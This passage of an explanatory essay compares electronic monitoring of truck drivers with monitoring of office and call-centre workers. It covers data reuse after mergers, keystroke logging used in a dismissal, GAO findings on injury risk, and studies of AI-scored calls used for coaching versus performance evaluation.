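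Companies that merge can also put data to new uses. Automotive Fleet's *Nexar-Nauto Merger Aims to Give Fleets Better Safety Intelligence* (2026) describes a plan to combine more than 10 billion miles of driving history with Nexar's AI models. Data from drivers whose employers bought cameras for their own trucks will presumably help train products for other companies. The drivers probably had no say in this, though it may never harm them.

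Employers have also put office workers' data to other uses. The Australian insurer IAG examined laptop records for an employee of 18 years who was working from home. In one month, she had typed nothing in up to 85% of her working hours, according to iTnews' *IAG used keystroke logging to investigate productivity of remote worker*. IAG dismissed her, and Australia's Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal in July 2023, as Hunt & Hunt's *FWC confirm Employers right to monitor employees WFH* (2023) explains. IAG's evidence included logs of her connections to the company network, which employers commonly keep for security. Such reuse can be legitimate, since an employer may need evidence that someone is not working.

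Ordinary records can also reveal things nobody set out to measure. NYU's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted* describes a month-long study of 18 agents in a South Korean city's call centre. The length of a call, the type of inquiry and the agent's notes were among the strongest predictors of the agent's stress after the call. An employer could use such predictions to offer breaks, or to avoid promoting people who find the work stressful. The study was very small, but call centres already hold this kind of data.

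Trade associations told GAO that most monitoring tools were designed for safety and security and could measure productivity poorly. American workers have little federal protection against employers reusing data from these tools to measure productivity, and GAO found that several agencies had withdrawn their guidance on workplace surveillance or were reconsidering it. Nobody knows how often employers do this.

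### Where driving is different

Most people killed in truck crashes are outside the truck. A call agent who speaks too slowly endangers nobody, so an employer needs a much better reason to film office workers' faces all day than a trucking company needs to film its drivers, even if the software is identical.

A drowsy driver may crash within seconds, so an alarm has to sound before anyone can check it. In an office, a manager usually has days to investigate. There is rarely a good reason to let software discipline someone before a person has looked at the evidence.

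Police and insurers count crashes independently of in-cab monitoring, so researchers could check whether electronic logs had made trucks safer. In many offices, the monitoring system provides the only measure of good work, so gaming is harder to detect. Call centres are a partial exception. An insurer's call centre, for example, can count how many customers ring back. With thousands of calls a day, it could also test an AI coach much faster than a trucking company could.

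The evidence that monitoring improves safety is weaker outside vehicles. Of the 122 studies that GAO reviewed, 13 found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury and four found that it increased the risk. We can't tell much from these counts about how many injuries monitoring prevents, because at least one of the favourable studies looked at whether a wristband could identify unsafe behaviour. The people GAO interviewed mostly expected benefits when employers monitored hazards, and more injuries when employers monitored speed.

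Drivers' experience may also overstate the harm that monitoring does to desk workers. In a separate paper on digital monitoring, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that tracking people with cameras, wearable sensors or GPS was consistently associated with worse working conditions, including less autonomy and more intense work. Monitoring computer activity had only modest negative associations, or none. But jobs that involve physical tracking may have been harder to begin with, and the data on computer monitoring may not reflect newer AI that evaluates every conversation.

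Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work*, interviewed 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, who tended to trace their concerns to company culture, business models and relationships with managers more than to the technology. When a South Korean union federation surveyed call-centre workers about AI, 60.8% reported worse conditions, according to Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*. But many of these workers were dealing with customers' complaints about AI systems, so the figure doesn't measure how they felt about being monitored.

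Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* compares employers that used AI assessments of calls only for coaching with employers that used them to evaluate performance. Workers who received the assessments only as coaching could follow the suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest. The performance evaluations often lacked context and became somewhat arbitrary. A truck driver can likewise ignore a mistaken tip from an avatar, unless the same mistake also lowers a safety score that affects the driver's pay.
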